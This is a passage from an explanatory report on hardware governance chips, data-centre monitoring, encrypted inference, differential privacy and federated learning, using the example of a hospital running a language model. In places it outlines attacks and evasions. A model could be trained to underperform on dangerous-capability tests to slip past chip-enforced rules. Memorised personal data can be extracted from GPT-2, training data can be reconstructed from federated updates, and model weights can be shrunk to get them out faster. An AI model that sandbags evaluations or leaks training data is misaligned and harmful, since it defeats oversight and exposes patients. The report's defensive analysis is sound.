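3. Guarantee processors on different devices exchange these records and combine them into one statement.
4. If someone has switched on a set of rules, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks them.

The third step protects trade secrets. Suppose four devices trained a model together and did 2 × 10^24, 3 × 10^24, 1 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 8 × 10^24, so they can sign a statement that the training took fewer than 10^25. A foreign government can check the signature without learning the exact total or anything about the model.

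With the same hardware, the developer in the hospital example could encrypt the model's weights so that only specified flexHEG devices can decrypt them, and let those devices run the model only with its safeguards in place. The hospital could then use the model privately, and neither the hospital nor the cloud company could copy it.

The people involved decide who sets the rules. Petrie and colleagues describe options ranging from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments that have to agree. They want the design to be open source so that rival states can inspect it. They keep the circuit that reacts to tampering separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger that circuit remotely.

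But another part of the design gives outsiders similar power. The guarantee processor could, for example, require a firmware update every three months and stop the chip if none arrives. This would keep security fixes and rules up to date, but whoever signs the updates could stop every chip by withholding them. Requiring several governments to approve each update would make abuse harder, but it would also make delays more likely.

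Some rules would also be hard to check. A flexHEG device could refuse to continue training a model that scores too high on a test of dangerous abilities, but a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

They are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, though early versions may have weaker security and simpler rules, and strong physical protection could take several years. Ansari's engineering concerns are that one faulty or compromised guarantee processor undermines everything its device reports, and that nobody has published how much passing all of a chip's traffic through a second processor would slow the chip. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3% of computing power covers only the encryption of traffic between GPUs.

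### Recording what enters and leaves

Monitoring the cables requires no changes to the chips, so it could work with hardware that data centres already have. MIRI designed its enclosure around a device by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a cluster. The device uses a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it, cuts the copy into blocks and keeps only a hash of each block. The data centre's owner has to store the original data.

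Months later, an auditor can pick some blocks at random and ask for the data. The owner can't invent a harmless substitute, because its hash wouldn't match. The auditor can then check the data against what the owner declared, for example by running the declared model on the recorded prompts to see whether it produces the recorded replies.

Hashes take up very little space. A cable that carries one gigabit per second moves 10.8 terabytes a day, and with one 32-byte hash per megabyte, the tap stores about 350 megabytes a day. The owner has to store the traffic itself, which comes to nearly four petabytes (4,000 terabytes) a year for each such cable. The rules also have to treat missing data as a violation, because otherwise an owner with something to hide could blame a broken disk.

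A hash normally reveals nothing about the data unless the message is short and predictable. If a block contained only "yes" or "no", an auditor could hash both words and see which one matches. Mixing a secret random number into each block prevents this, as long as the owner must disclose the number in an audit.

### Limiting what can leave

Hashes help to discover a theft but don't prevent one. A limit on outgoing data can at least make it slow. The time to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A one-terabyte weight file has 8 × 10^12 bits, so at one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, it takes 1,000 days:

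| Limit on outgoing data | Hospital's model (140 gigabytes) | One-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 19 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 31 hours | 9 days |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 140 days | 1,000 days |

This works because text is tiny compared with model weights. A page of text is about 3,000 bytes, so one gigabyte a day is enough for about 330,000 one-page patient summaries, far more than a hospital needs. A public chatbot that sends a page a day to each of ten million users would need 30 gigabytes a day, and at that rate a thief could copy the terabyte of weights in about a month. Very strict limits therefore suit internal or specialised systems better than popular ones.

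A thief can get a model past a limit on outgoing data sooner by shrinking the file. Storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen makes the model slightly worse but would cut a 1,000-day theft to 250 days. The limit has to apply to the whole site, because ten cables with a one-gigabyte limit each would cut the 1,000 days to 100. A device that the server's administrators can't reconfigure has to enforce the limit, since a thief who has broken into the server may have their passwords.

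The usual reasons to ask for an exception are backups and transfers of new models. Under Thiergart and colleagues' rule, weights travel between sites only on encrypted physical media. This would remove the need for an exception, but the portable drives would then need guarding.

US officials have asked for comments on limiting chips' communication outside a pre-approved group to less than one gigabyte per second, so that nobody could join many small groups into a cluster for training a large model. At that speed, a thief could still copy out a terabyte of model weights in 17 minutes, so the limit would not protect against theft. It is also becoming less useful against unauthorised training. According to Ansari, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

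## Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption works on encrypted data, while secure multi-party computation splits the data among several parties. Both keep the patient's record unreadable on a rented server even while the model is using it, so a technician who taps the memory modules of one machine learns nothing. However, these methods make a language model hundreds of times slower at best, a far greater slowdown than with confidential computing.

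### Adding and multiplying without the key

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital encrypts a record on its own computer and sends the ciphertext to the server. The server runs the model's calculations on the ciphertext and produces an encrypted summary, which it can't read. The hospital decrypts the summary with a secret key that it never shared.

A toy scheme for single digits shows how this can work. The hospital's secret key is 1001. To encrypt a digit, the hospital adds a small random multiple of 10 and a large random multiple of 1001:

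- 3 becomes 3 + 20 + 57 × 1001 = 57,080
- 2 becomes 2 + 10 + 84 × 1001 = 84,096

To decrypt, the hospital divides by 1001 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. For 57,080 the remainder is 23, so the message is 3. The server doesn't know the key but can still add and multiply the ciphertexts:

| Server's calculation | Remainder after dividing by 1001 | Decrypted digit | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|---|
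| 57,080 + 84,096 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| 57,080 × 84,096 | 276 | 6 | 6 |
| 57,080 × 84,096 × 84,096 | 309 | 9 | 2 (from 12) |

The last line goes wrong because of noise, the small random amount added to each message. The scheme needs noise because without it every encryption of 0 would be an exact multiple of 1001, and an attacker could work out the key from a few of them. Adding two ciphertexts adds their small parts (23 + 12 = 35), but multiplying them multiplies the small parts (23 × 12 = 276). Another multiplication by 12 gives 3,312, which is larger than the key, so the remainder no longer gives the right answer. Real schemes use far larger values and allow more multiplications, but still only a limited number.

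Bootstrapping removes this limit. The hospital gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key. The server then runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using the noisy ciphertext and the encrypted key as inputs. This produces a new ciphertext of the same message, whose noise comes only from the bootstrapping. If that leaves room for at least one more multiplication, the server can continue computing indefinitely. The researcher Craig Gentry showed that fully homomorphic encryption could work about thirty years after it was first proposed, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*.

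### Approximate numbers in the CKKS scheme

Language models calculate with decimals, and most encrypted versions handle them with a scheme called CKKS, after its inventors' initials. CKKS multiplies each decimal by a scale and rounds it to a whole number. With a scale of 1,000, 3.14 becomes 3,140 and 2.5 becomes 2,500. The server multiplies these in encrypted form to get 7,850,000, which has a scale of a million, so it divides the encrypted result by 1,000 to get 7,850, which represents 7.85. CKKS treats noise as a rounding error, so the hospital might get 7.8502 rather than 7.85. A language model can usually tolerate that, because it works with rounded numbers anyway. But each division uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further multiplications, and bootstrapping has to restore it.

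One CKKS ciphertext holds thousands of numbers in separate slots. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for running models such as Llama-3-8B on a single Nvidia A100 GPU, uses 32,768 slots. With its settings, a full-size ciphertext takes about 29 megabytes, compared with 64 kilobytes for the same numbers unencrypted at 16 bits each. This growth causes what *AEGIS* (2026) calls a "memory explosion". It also slows systems with several GPUs, which have to exchange multiple full ciphertexts to pass on a single token.

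The server can add or multiply all slots at once, but it can't directly pick out one number. To combine numbers in different slots, it has to rotate the whole row. For example, to add up 1, 2, 3 and 4, it rotates the row by two places to get 3, 4, 1, 2 and adds this to the original, which gives 4, 6, 4, 6. Rotating that by one place and adding again puts the total, 10, in every slot. Multiplying by a model's weights takes many such rotations.

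In the standard set-up, the server combines encrypted inputs with unencrypted weights. *Traveling Salesman-Based Token Ordering Improves Stability in Homomorphically Encrypted Language Models* (2025) uses this set-up. This arrangement protects the hospital's data from both the developer and the cloud company, but on a rented server the cloud company can read the developer's weights.

### Why the non-linear steps cost so much

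A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, alternates between matrix multiplications and non-linear steps. The matrix multiplications, which multiply numbers by weights and add the results, make up most of the computation. In the non-linear steps, softmax turns scores into proportions that add up to one, normalisation rescales a row of numbers to a standard size, and an activation function such as GELU reduces negative values to almost zero.

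The non-linear steps take little time on an ordinary GPU. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), which reviewed 62 systems, found that these steps dominate the running time under encryption. Multiplying by unencrypted weights uses little of a ciphertext's capacity, since each number goes through only one multiplication. But softmax needs exponentials and a division, and normalisation needs the inverse of a square root. CKKS has none of these operations, so the server has to approximate them with long chains of additions and multiplications.

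One way to find 1/√x is to start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y × (3 − x × y²) / 2. For x = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472, then 0.4977, then 0.49998, approaching the correct answer of 0.5. Each round needs up to three multiplications one after another, so the calculation uses far more capacity than a matrix multiplication, and the server has to bootstrap sooner. The first guess also has to suit x, which the server can't see. If x is far larger than the designers expected, the guesses move away from the answer and the output is nonsense.

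Many researchers therefore change the model by replacing GELU with a simple polynomial or replacing softmax with a function that is easier to compute. This saves time but can reduce accuracy. Das and colleagues found that none of the headline speed-ups in the 62 papers they examined came from better cryptography alone.

### Splitting numbers between two servers

Secure multi-party computation can work without ciphertexts. Suppose the hospital has the number 12, the developer has a weight of 5, and two separate companies run servers A and B. The hospital and the developer each split their number into two random shares that add up to it modulo 100, meaning that only the last two digits of the sum are kept.

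| | Server A | Server B | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's number | 67 | 45 | 12 |
| Developer's weight | 31 | 74 | 5 |
| Sum | 98 | 19 | 17 |

Server A's share, 67, could belong to any secret from 0 to 99, depending on the other share, so it reveals nothing about the secret. To add the two secrets, each server adds its own shares without communicating with the other. The results, 98 and 19, are shares of 17.

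Multiplication needs preparation. Before the calculation, a trusted dealer or a separate protocol creates a Beaver triple, which is two random numbers and their product (here 8, 3 and 24), and splits all three numbers between the servers.

| | Server A | Server B | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| v | 91 | 12 | 3 |
| w = u × v | 37 | 87 | 24 |

The servers then multiply 12 by 5 as follows:

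1. Each server subtracts its share of u from its share of the hospital's number. A gets 17 and B gets 87. They exchange these results and add them to get d = 4, which is 12 − 8.
2. They do the same with v and the weight. A gets 40 and B gets 62, so e = 2, which is 5 − 3.
3. Server A calculates 37 + 4 × 91 + 2 × 50 + 4 × 2 = 509 and keeps 9.
4. Server B calculates 87 + 4 × 12 + 2 × 58 = 251 and keeps 51.

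The shares 9 and 51 add up to 60, the correct product. This works because 12 × 5 = (u + d) × (v + e) = w + d × v + e × u + d × e. Both servers know d and e, but they can't learn anything about 12 and 5 from them as long as u and v are random and secret. The servers have to use each triple only once. If they used the same u for two patients, the difference between the two values of d would equal the difference between the patients' numbers.

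This protection assumes that the two servers do not collude. If their operators compare 67 and 45, they learn the hospital's number. A hacker who breaks into both servers learns it too, so two servers at the same cloud company would offer little protection. The hospital can instead run one of the servers itself. It then does not need to trust a second company, but it has to do much of the work. Most systems also assume that every party follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from what it receives. Protection against parties that cheat has considerably higher overhead.

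A matrix multiplication takes one exchange of messages, but a non-linear step takes many, and each exchange takes longer if the servers are in different cities. For example, the servers can't tell from either share alone whether a shared number is negative. They might use a garbled circuit, an encrypted version of a logic circuit that compares the numbers bit by bit. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a hybrid that does the linear arithmetic on shares and uses garbled circuits only for the non-linear steps.

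### What encrypted models have achieved

The Belgian-American start-up Belfort released Bel-0, a research preview of a fully encrypted language model, on 30 November 2026. It runs Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights. In *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, De Poorter (2026) calls Bel-0 the first large language model to run entirely on encrypted data and puts its speed at two tokens per second. Belfort's *Current limitations* gives the more exact figure of 1.7.

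*FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers and a variant of multi-party computation in which a dealer prepares keys for the non-linear steps. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) tests DNAGPT, a model that classifies DNA sequences.

| | Bel-0 | FuseFSS | DNAGPT test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Homomorphic encryption | Two-server computation | Homomorphic encryption with help from the client |
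| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | BERT-large, about 340 million weights | DNAGPT, 12 layers |
| Input | Up to 128 tokens | 128 tokens | 103 tokens |
| Hardware | Eight B200 GPUs | Two RTX PRO 6000 GPUs | One GPU |
| Encrypted time | 0.6 seconds per token | 3.0 seconds per input | 6,683 seconds per input |
| Unencrypted time (rough estimate) | 2 milliseconds per token on one B200 | A few milliseconds | Milliseconds |
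| Data sent | About 1.4 megabytes with a 100-token answer | 2.4 gigabytes, plus 37 gigabytes of keys | Not measured |

The Llama estimate comes from the time a B200 needs to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory at roughly 8 terabytes per second. By that estimate, Bel-0 is about 300 times slower, and it uses eight times as many GPUs. The real gap is wider because a GPU working on unencrypted data can serve many users at once, while Bel-0 serves one.

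A 100-token summary would take Bel-0 about a minute, which is acceptable for work that runs overnight. The 128-token prompt limit is a bigger problem for the hospital, since it allows only about 100 words of a patient's record. All users of the preview also share one secret key, which Belfort has published, so anyone who intercepts a request can read it. Belfort says testers have already used the system with their own keys. Each user who does this has to upload about 45 gigabytes of keys for the server to compute with.

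FuseFSS is quick once its keys are in place, but it needs new keys for every input. Sending 37 gigabytes of keys over the fast local network that the paper uses for its projections would take 37 seconds, more than ten times as long as the calculation. FuseFSS still improves on an earlier system, SIGMA, which needs 49 gigabytes of keys and 4.0 seconds of calculation for the same task.

The DNAGPT test took almost two hours even though the server avoided the hardest part, computing the non-linear steps on encrypted data. It sent each of these steps back to the client, which decrypted the numbers, did the step exactly and encrypted the results. When the researchers approximated the steps on the server instead, one layer worked, but the set-up for chaining layers together needed more than the 80 gigabytes of GPU memory available. Sending steps back to the client is also risky for a developer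 with secret weights, because a client that sees enough inputs and outputs of a matrix multiplication can solve for the matrix. This didn't matter in the test because DNAGPT's weights are public.

Evidence on accuracy is limited. The encrypted DNAGPT was tested on only one input, where it gave the same label as the ordinary model, with intermediate errors below one part in a million. De Poorter does not compare Bel-0's answers with those of unencrypted Llama.

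The hospital's model has 70 billion weights, almost nine times as many as Bel-0. Das and colleagues projected that existing methods would take between about two minutes and four hours per token at that size, compared with tens of milliseconds unencrypted. The two-minute figure leaves out 1.4 terabytes of keys, which would take 20 minutes to send over a fast line. Das and colleagues stopped collecting papers in July, before Bel-0 came out, and Bel-0 is much faster than these projections. If Bel-0's time per token grew in proportion to the number of weights, the hospital's model would take about five seconds per token, or roughly nine minutes for a 100-token summary. This assumes that the larger model and its ciphertexts would fit in memory, which they may not.

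Claims that one system is faster than another need caution. Of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems, Das and colleagues found only one that they could compare directly. The systems in the other pairs differed in, for example, what they protected, which overheads they counted or how they changed the model. Belfort's claim to be more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes is open to the same doubt. Some published times are also partly calculated. The Cachemir paper, for example, estimates the system's full run time from separate timings of its modules, and the speeds of competing systems from the number of operations.

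### Dedicated chips

Intel has measured the speed of its encryption chip, Heracles, which it demonstrated in February 2026. *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the chip does the arithmetic of homomorphic encryption 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core Intel server processor. In a live demonstration, a voter checked an encrypted ballot against an encrypted database. The lookup took 14 microseconds on Heracles and 15 milliseconds on the server processor, according to *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty* (Root.cz). At those speeds, checking 100 million ballots would take 23 minutes on Heracles and 17 days on the server processor.

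A comparison with GPUs would be more useful for AI. In *EncryptedLLM*, De Castro, Escudero and colleagues (2025) ran an encrypted version of the small language model GPT-2 more than 200 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. If that ratio held for Intel's tests, Heracles would be between 5 and 28 times faster than a GPU. This is only a rough guess, because the tasks and processors differ, and neither the arithmetic tests nor the ballot lookup involved a language model.

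Niobium, a company in Ohio, has published much less. Its encrypted cloud service, The Fog, was in private beta in April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The service runs on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. Niobium says it is up to twice as fast as any GPU or accelerator on the market, but SecurityBrief notes that nobody has independently verified this. Niobium is also developing a custom chip, which Samsung is to make. Niobium (2026) promises practical speeds for this chip in its February press release but gives no measurements.

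University researchers have also built working chips. *YATA* (Matsuoka and Sato, 2026) presents one that speeds up the most demanding part of bootstrapping in a different scheme, TFHE, partly by compressing the large keys it fetches from memory.

### Where people use these methods now

Computing on encrypted data is already practical for small, fixed tasks. iPhones use homomorphic encryption to look up an unknown caller's number without revealing it to the company that runs the directory. Employers in Boston have used multi-party computation to calculate the local gender pay gap without showing anyone their payrolls.

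Lookups take little computation because they need little multiplication. Suppose a server has a table with the entries 40, 75 and 20, and the hospital wants the second one. The hospital sends encryptions of 0, 1 and 0. The server multiplies each by the matching entry and adds the results, which gives an encryption of 75. The server can't tell which entry the hospital chose, but it has to process the whole table every time, because skipping an entry would reveal that the hospital didn't want it. Totals and averages also take little computation, since they consist mostly of additions.

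Running small classifiers on encrypted data is also feasible. Google's HEIR is a compiler that turns an ordinary program into one that works on encrypted data. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, says HEIR can convert trained machine-learning models and points to four examples that Kun calls small but nontrivial. A hospital, for example, could use such a classifier to sort records by urgency while keeping free-text summaries on a faster system.

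### Will hardware close the gap?

The optimists can point to Bel-0, which produces 1.7 tokens per second when, according to Belfort, earlier systems took minutes per token. It ran on ordinary GPUs, so specialised chips should make it faster. Sharing the hardware would lower the cost. Belfort estimates that several users on one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or a 100-token summary for less than four cents. The company plans to serve several users at once in 2027, to move to models of 27 and 70 billion weights, and by 2029 to have hardware that makes encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house. Belfort has an interest in this forecast, and of its speed and cost figures for Bel-0, only the 1.7 tokens per second was measured.

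Ordinary AI models keep growing, however. Das and colleagues found that the largest conventional model run with full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while the largest public models had passed a trillion. Faster chips also don't reduce the time spent sending data over the network. The multi-party systems in Das and colleagues' projections send 18 to 58 gigabytes per token for a 70-billion-weight model, which would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit connection even if the calculation were instant. ITdaily's *Intel Heracles chip keeps your secrets* describes Heracles as a proof of concept and notes that few encrypted workloads exist for it to speed up, which gives chip makers little reason to produce such chips in volume.

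Homomorphic encryption seems more likely than multi-party computation to benefit from new hardware, because it is limited mainly by computation and memory on the server. Overnight jobs on small models could become affordable within a few years if Belfort's estimates are roughly right. Live conversation with the largest models would require much bigger improvements than any chip has yet demonstrated.

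### Hidden data and wrong answers

Neither method, in its usual form, shows that the server ran the right model. Belfort acknowledges that a server could run a different model and return its result as a valid encryption. For example, a cloud company could save money by running a smaller model. The hospital would get a worse summary, but it would still decrypt correctly.

The server can also alter data it can't read. In the toy scheme, adding 1 to the ciphertext 57,080 turns the hospital's 3 into a 4. AES-GCM, the method for encrypting stored files, would detect such a change, but a homomorphic scheme has to accept changes because calculating on a ciphertext means changing it. The hospital would need a separate proof that the server computed correctly, which adds more work.

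Encryption also hides the prompt from the developer's safety filters, although *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a filter that works on encrypted prompts. Whoever runs the server can still see when the hospital sends a request, how large it is and which network address it comes from.

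## Differential privacy and federated learning

Encryption can hide patient records while a computer works on them, but it doesn't limit what a model trained on those records may reveal later. So far the hospital has only used a finished model, but suppose the developer now wants to train the model on records from several hospitals to improve its summaries. Everyone who uses the new model will get answers that depend on those records.

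Memorisation means that a model can reproduce parts of its training data. Cloudflare's Chinese-language introduction to the subject, *拥有数据的同时隐藏数据*, describes how researchers got GPT-2 to output a real person's name, address and phone number, which had appeared in its training data only once. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to find out whether the developer trained on it, for example by testing whether the model predicts its wording unusually well. If the training data came from an HIV clinic, confirming that a person's record was used reveals a diagnosis. Filters for personal data in a model's output can catch some copied text, but they don't change what the model has memorised.

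Deleting names from the records is not enough either. In 1997 Latanya Sweeney identified the governor of Massachusetts in a medical database that contained no names by matching gender, zip code and birth date against the public voter register. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft written for NIST, cites her finding that these three details single out 87% of the US population.

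### What epsilon and delta mean

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. A procedure M with some randomness in it, such as a training run, is differentially private if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. If ε and δ (delta) were both zero, every result would be equally likely with or without the record, so the model could learn nothing from its data.

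Suppose an insurer wants to know whether an HIV clinic's model was trained on a certain patient's record. If δ is negligible, studying the model can multiply the insurer's odds by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 for an ε of 1 and 2,981 for an ε of 8. The table shows how confident the insurer could become.

| Insurer's initial estimate | Upper limit at ε = 1 | Upper limit at ε = 2 | Upper limit at ε = 8 |
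|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 99.97% |

Real attacks may fall far short of these limits. But at ε = 8, the guarantee no longer prevents the insurer from becoming almost certain.

Delta (δ) allows for rare failures. Near and Darais point out that a procedure could pick one of n people at random, publish that person's full record and still satisfy the definition if δ is greater than 1/n. Delta should therefore normally be much smaller than 1/n.

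Privacy budgets add up, so ten analyses of the same data with an ε of 0.1 each have a total ε of at most 1. But people can't weaken the guarantee by working with a finished result unless they go back to the data. A developer can therefore publish a model trained with differential privacy, and attackers can query it as often as they like without exceeding the limits in the table.

Differential privacy doesn't prevent conclusions about people in general. If a model learns that a drug often causes a rash, an employer who knows that someone takes the drug can guess that they have had a rash, even if their record was never in the data.

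### Training with clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The usual private version, DP-SGD, works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch, in which each example has the same small chance of being included.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceed a fixed length. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
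3. It adds up the shortened gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The size of the noise is a fixed multiple of the length limit.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and adjusts the weights.
5. It calculates how much of the privacy budget the steps so far have used. Training has to end before the budget runs out.

Without the limit in step 2, one very unusual record could produce a gradient too large for the noise to hide. The random choice in step 1 also helps protect privacy, because an attacker doesn't know which training steps used a given record.

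Step 3 adds the same amount of noise regardless of how many examples are in the batch. Doubling the batch size halves the noise in the average, so private training works best with very large batches.

### VaultGemma

In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it trained with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 examples per batch.

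Each example is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 800 words, and the guarantee covers one sequence, not one person or document. A long document fills several sequences. Google also included some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For a text that appears in seven sequences, the budgets can add up to an ε of 14, which would let an attacker multiply their odds by 1.2 million. VaultGemma therefore gives good protection to a letter that appears once, but much less to a person whose details are on many web pages.

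The δ is less strict than it looks because it is about 1/n, where n is the number of training sequences (about 12.7 billion, from 13 trillion tokens). By itself, the definition would allow a procedure that publishes roughly one random sequence. DP-SGD does not do this, because the protection from its type of noise weakens gradually instead of failing all at once.

Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact copies and continuations that differed by up to 10% as memorised. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared had memorised some text, but they found no memorised text in VaultGemma. That result is compatible with a rate of up to about three in a million, and the test did not cover membership inference.

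The privacy comes at a high cost in quality:

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 probably comes from VaultGemma's use of Gemma 2's older design and training method rather than from private training.

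They called VaultGemma the largest openly available model trained with differential privacy from the start. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still chose it as the privately pre-trained model to study in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* in September 2026. The hospital's model has 70 times as many weights as VaultGemma.

### Private models and false statements

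Ramesh and colleagues asked models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real Wikipedia articles supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%. A Gemma 2 model with twice as many weights, trained on the same mix of data, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was released before the test articles were written.

A hospital is more likely to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on its own data. Ramesh and colleagues tested this with GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, on articles about recent AI products:

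| Training on the new articles | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 37.7% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning on the articles had no measurable benefit. The scores come from an automated checker that often disagreed with human raters, but the raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles.

One likely reason is that the noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. The model then fills gaps in its knowledge with false statements, when omitting the information would be safer. In a small experiment with 30 invented facts, GPT-2 trained with an ε of 13 or lower failed to learn even the facts it had seen 900 times. Larger datasets allow larger batches, so the problem is probably less severe in large training runs.

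Some of this loss is unavoidable for the hospital, because a guarantee that hides one patient's unusual reaction to a drug also makes it hard to learn about a side effect that appears in only three records. But private fine-tuning did not noticeably damage GPT-J's existing knowledge, so the developer could start with an ordinary model and use differential privacy only for the patient records. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can mislead, because the original training data remains unprotected.

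### Training without collecting the data

If the hospitals don't want to give the developer their records at all, they can use federated learning. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google, Apple and Meta all use it in their products. In the original version, a central server sends the current model to each hospital. Each hospital trains the model on its own records and returns only the changes to the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

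Model updates in federated learning can reveal the data used to compute them. Suppose a simple model predicts a patient's risk from age and blood pressure, and its error for one patient is 0.2. The gradient for each weight is the error times the input, and the gradient for the model's constant term is the error itself. A patient aged 54 with a blood pressure of 130 produces the update 10.8, 26 and 0.2. Dividing the first two numbers by the third recovers the patient's age and blood pressure.

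Larger models and batches make it harder, but not impossible, to reconstruct training data from updates. In a 2019 attack that Cloudflare describes, the attacker had only the average of eight users' updates, each based on one photo. The attacker started with eight random images, calculated the average update they would produce and kept adjusting the images until that update resembled the real one. The final images were close to the original photos.

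### Hiding each hospital's update

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In a common version, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose the updates are 4, 7 and 2, everyone keeps only the last two digits, and the secret numbers are 31 for A and B, 55 for A and C, and 12 for B and C:

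| Hospital | Calculation | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 31 + 55 | 90 |
| B | 7 − 31 + 12 | 88 |
| C | 2 − 55 − 12 | 35 |

The three numbers add up to 213, so the server keeps 13, which is 4 + 7 + 2. If a hospital loses its connection halfway, its random numbers no longer cancel out. The hospitals therefore use secret sharing to split their secrets among one another in advance, so that the remaining hospitals can help the server remove the leftover numbers.

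The sum can still reveal information, as the attack on the eight photos showed. Secure aggregation only hides who contributed what, so careful designers also use differential privacy to limit what the sum reveals.

The total amount of noise also depends on who adds it. If the participants trust the server, it can add noise of size s to the total. If they trust nobody, each of the n participants has to add noise of size s to its own update, and the noise in the total grows to s × √n. With 10,000 participants, that is 100 times as much. With secure aggregation, nobody sees the individual updates, so each participant can add noise of only size s/√n, and the total again has noise of size s. This works only if most participants add their share.

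### Google's move back to the server

Google has changed how it trains models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data and trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Google's servers do the training. Google still calls this federated learning because, since 2024, it has defined the term by the control people keep over their data rather than by where the computation happens.

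Before a phone uploads anything, it checks a public log for the exact programs that may process the data. A key service, which also runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Outsiders can read the code and check how it adds noise, which was impossible with the old server.

The system also needs less noise for the same guarantee. Previously, Google had to use whichever phones were charging and on Wi-Fi, so some contributed much more often than others. Now it collects the data first and can spread contributions evenly across phones. In one comparison after 5,000 rounds, this cut the maximum number of times a phone took part from eight to three, and the noise required from 9.54 to 5.16 times the length limit. In a test with 3.5 million devices per group, a model with a third of the privacy budget did about as well as the existing one on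 typing speed and corrections. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

So far, the models have at most 10 million weights, compared with the hospital's 70 billion. A TEE failure could also do more harm under the new design, because the server now holds the encrypted training data itself, whereas an attacker on the old server could at most get updates. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have security limitations, and researchers have already extracted keys from the same AMD and Intel technologies. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes how Google has combined TEEs with secure aggregation, but that system is for collecting usage statistics, not training models.

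### How a privacy guarantee can mislead

A vendor can truthfully advertise differential privacy and still protect very little, because the definition doesn't fix ε, δ or what counts as a record. In March 2025, NIST released the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers judge such claims, including promises that nobody can be re-identified. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid and list common "privacy hazards". The 2023 draft explains several of these hazards with examples.

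The unit of protection is at least as important as ε. In the draft's example, one customer buys 610 of the 632 lattes that a coffee stand sells in a month. A guarantee for single purchases hides whether the customer bought one latte more or less, but not whether they bought a few or several hundred. Similarly, if a hospital advertises an ε of 0.5 per visit, the total for a patient with 40 visits can reach 20. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data by default. They also warn that limits that reset every day or month don't hide habits that continue for longer.

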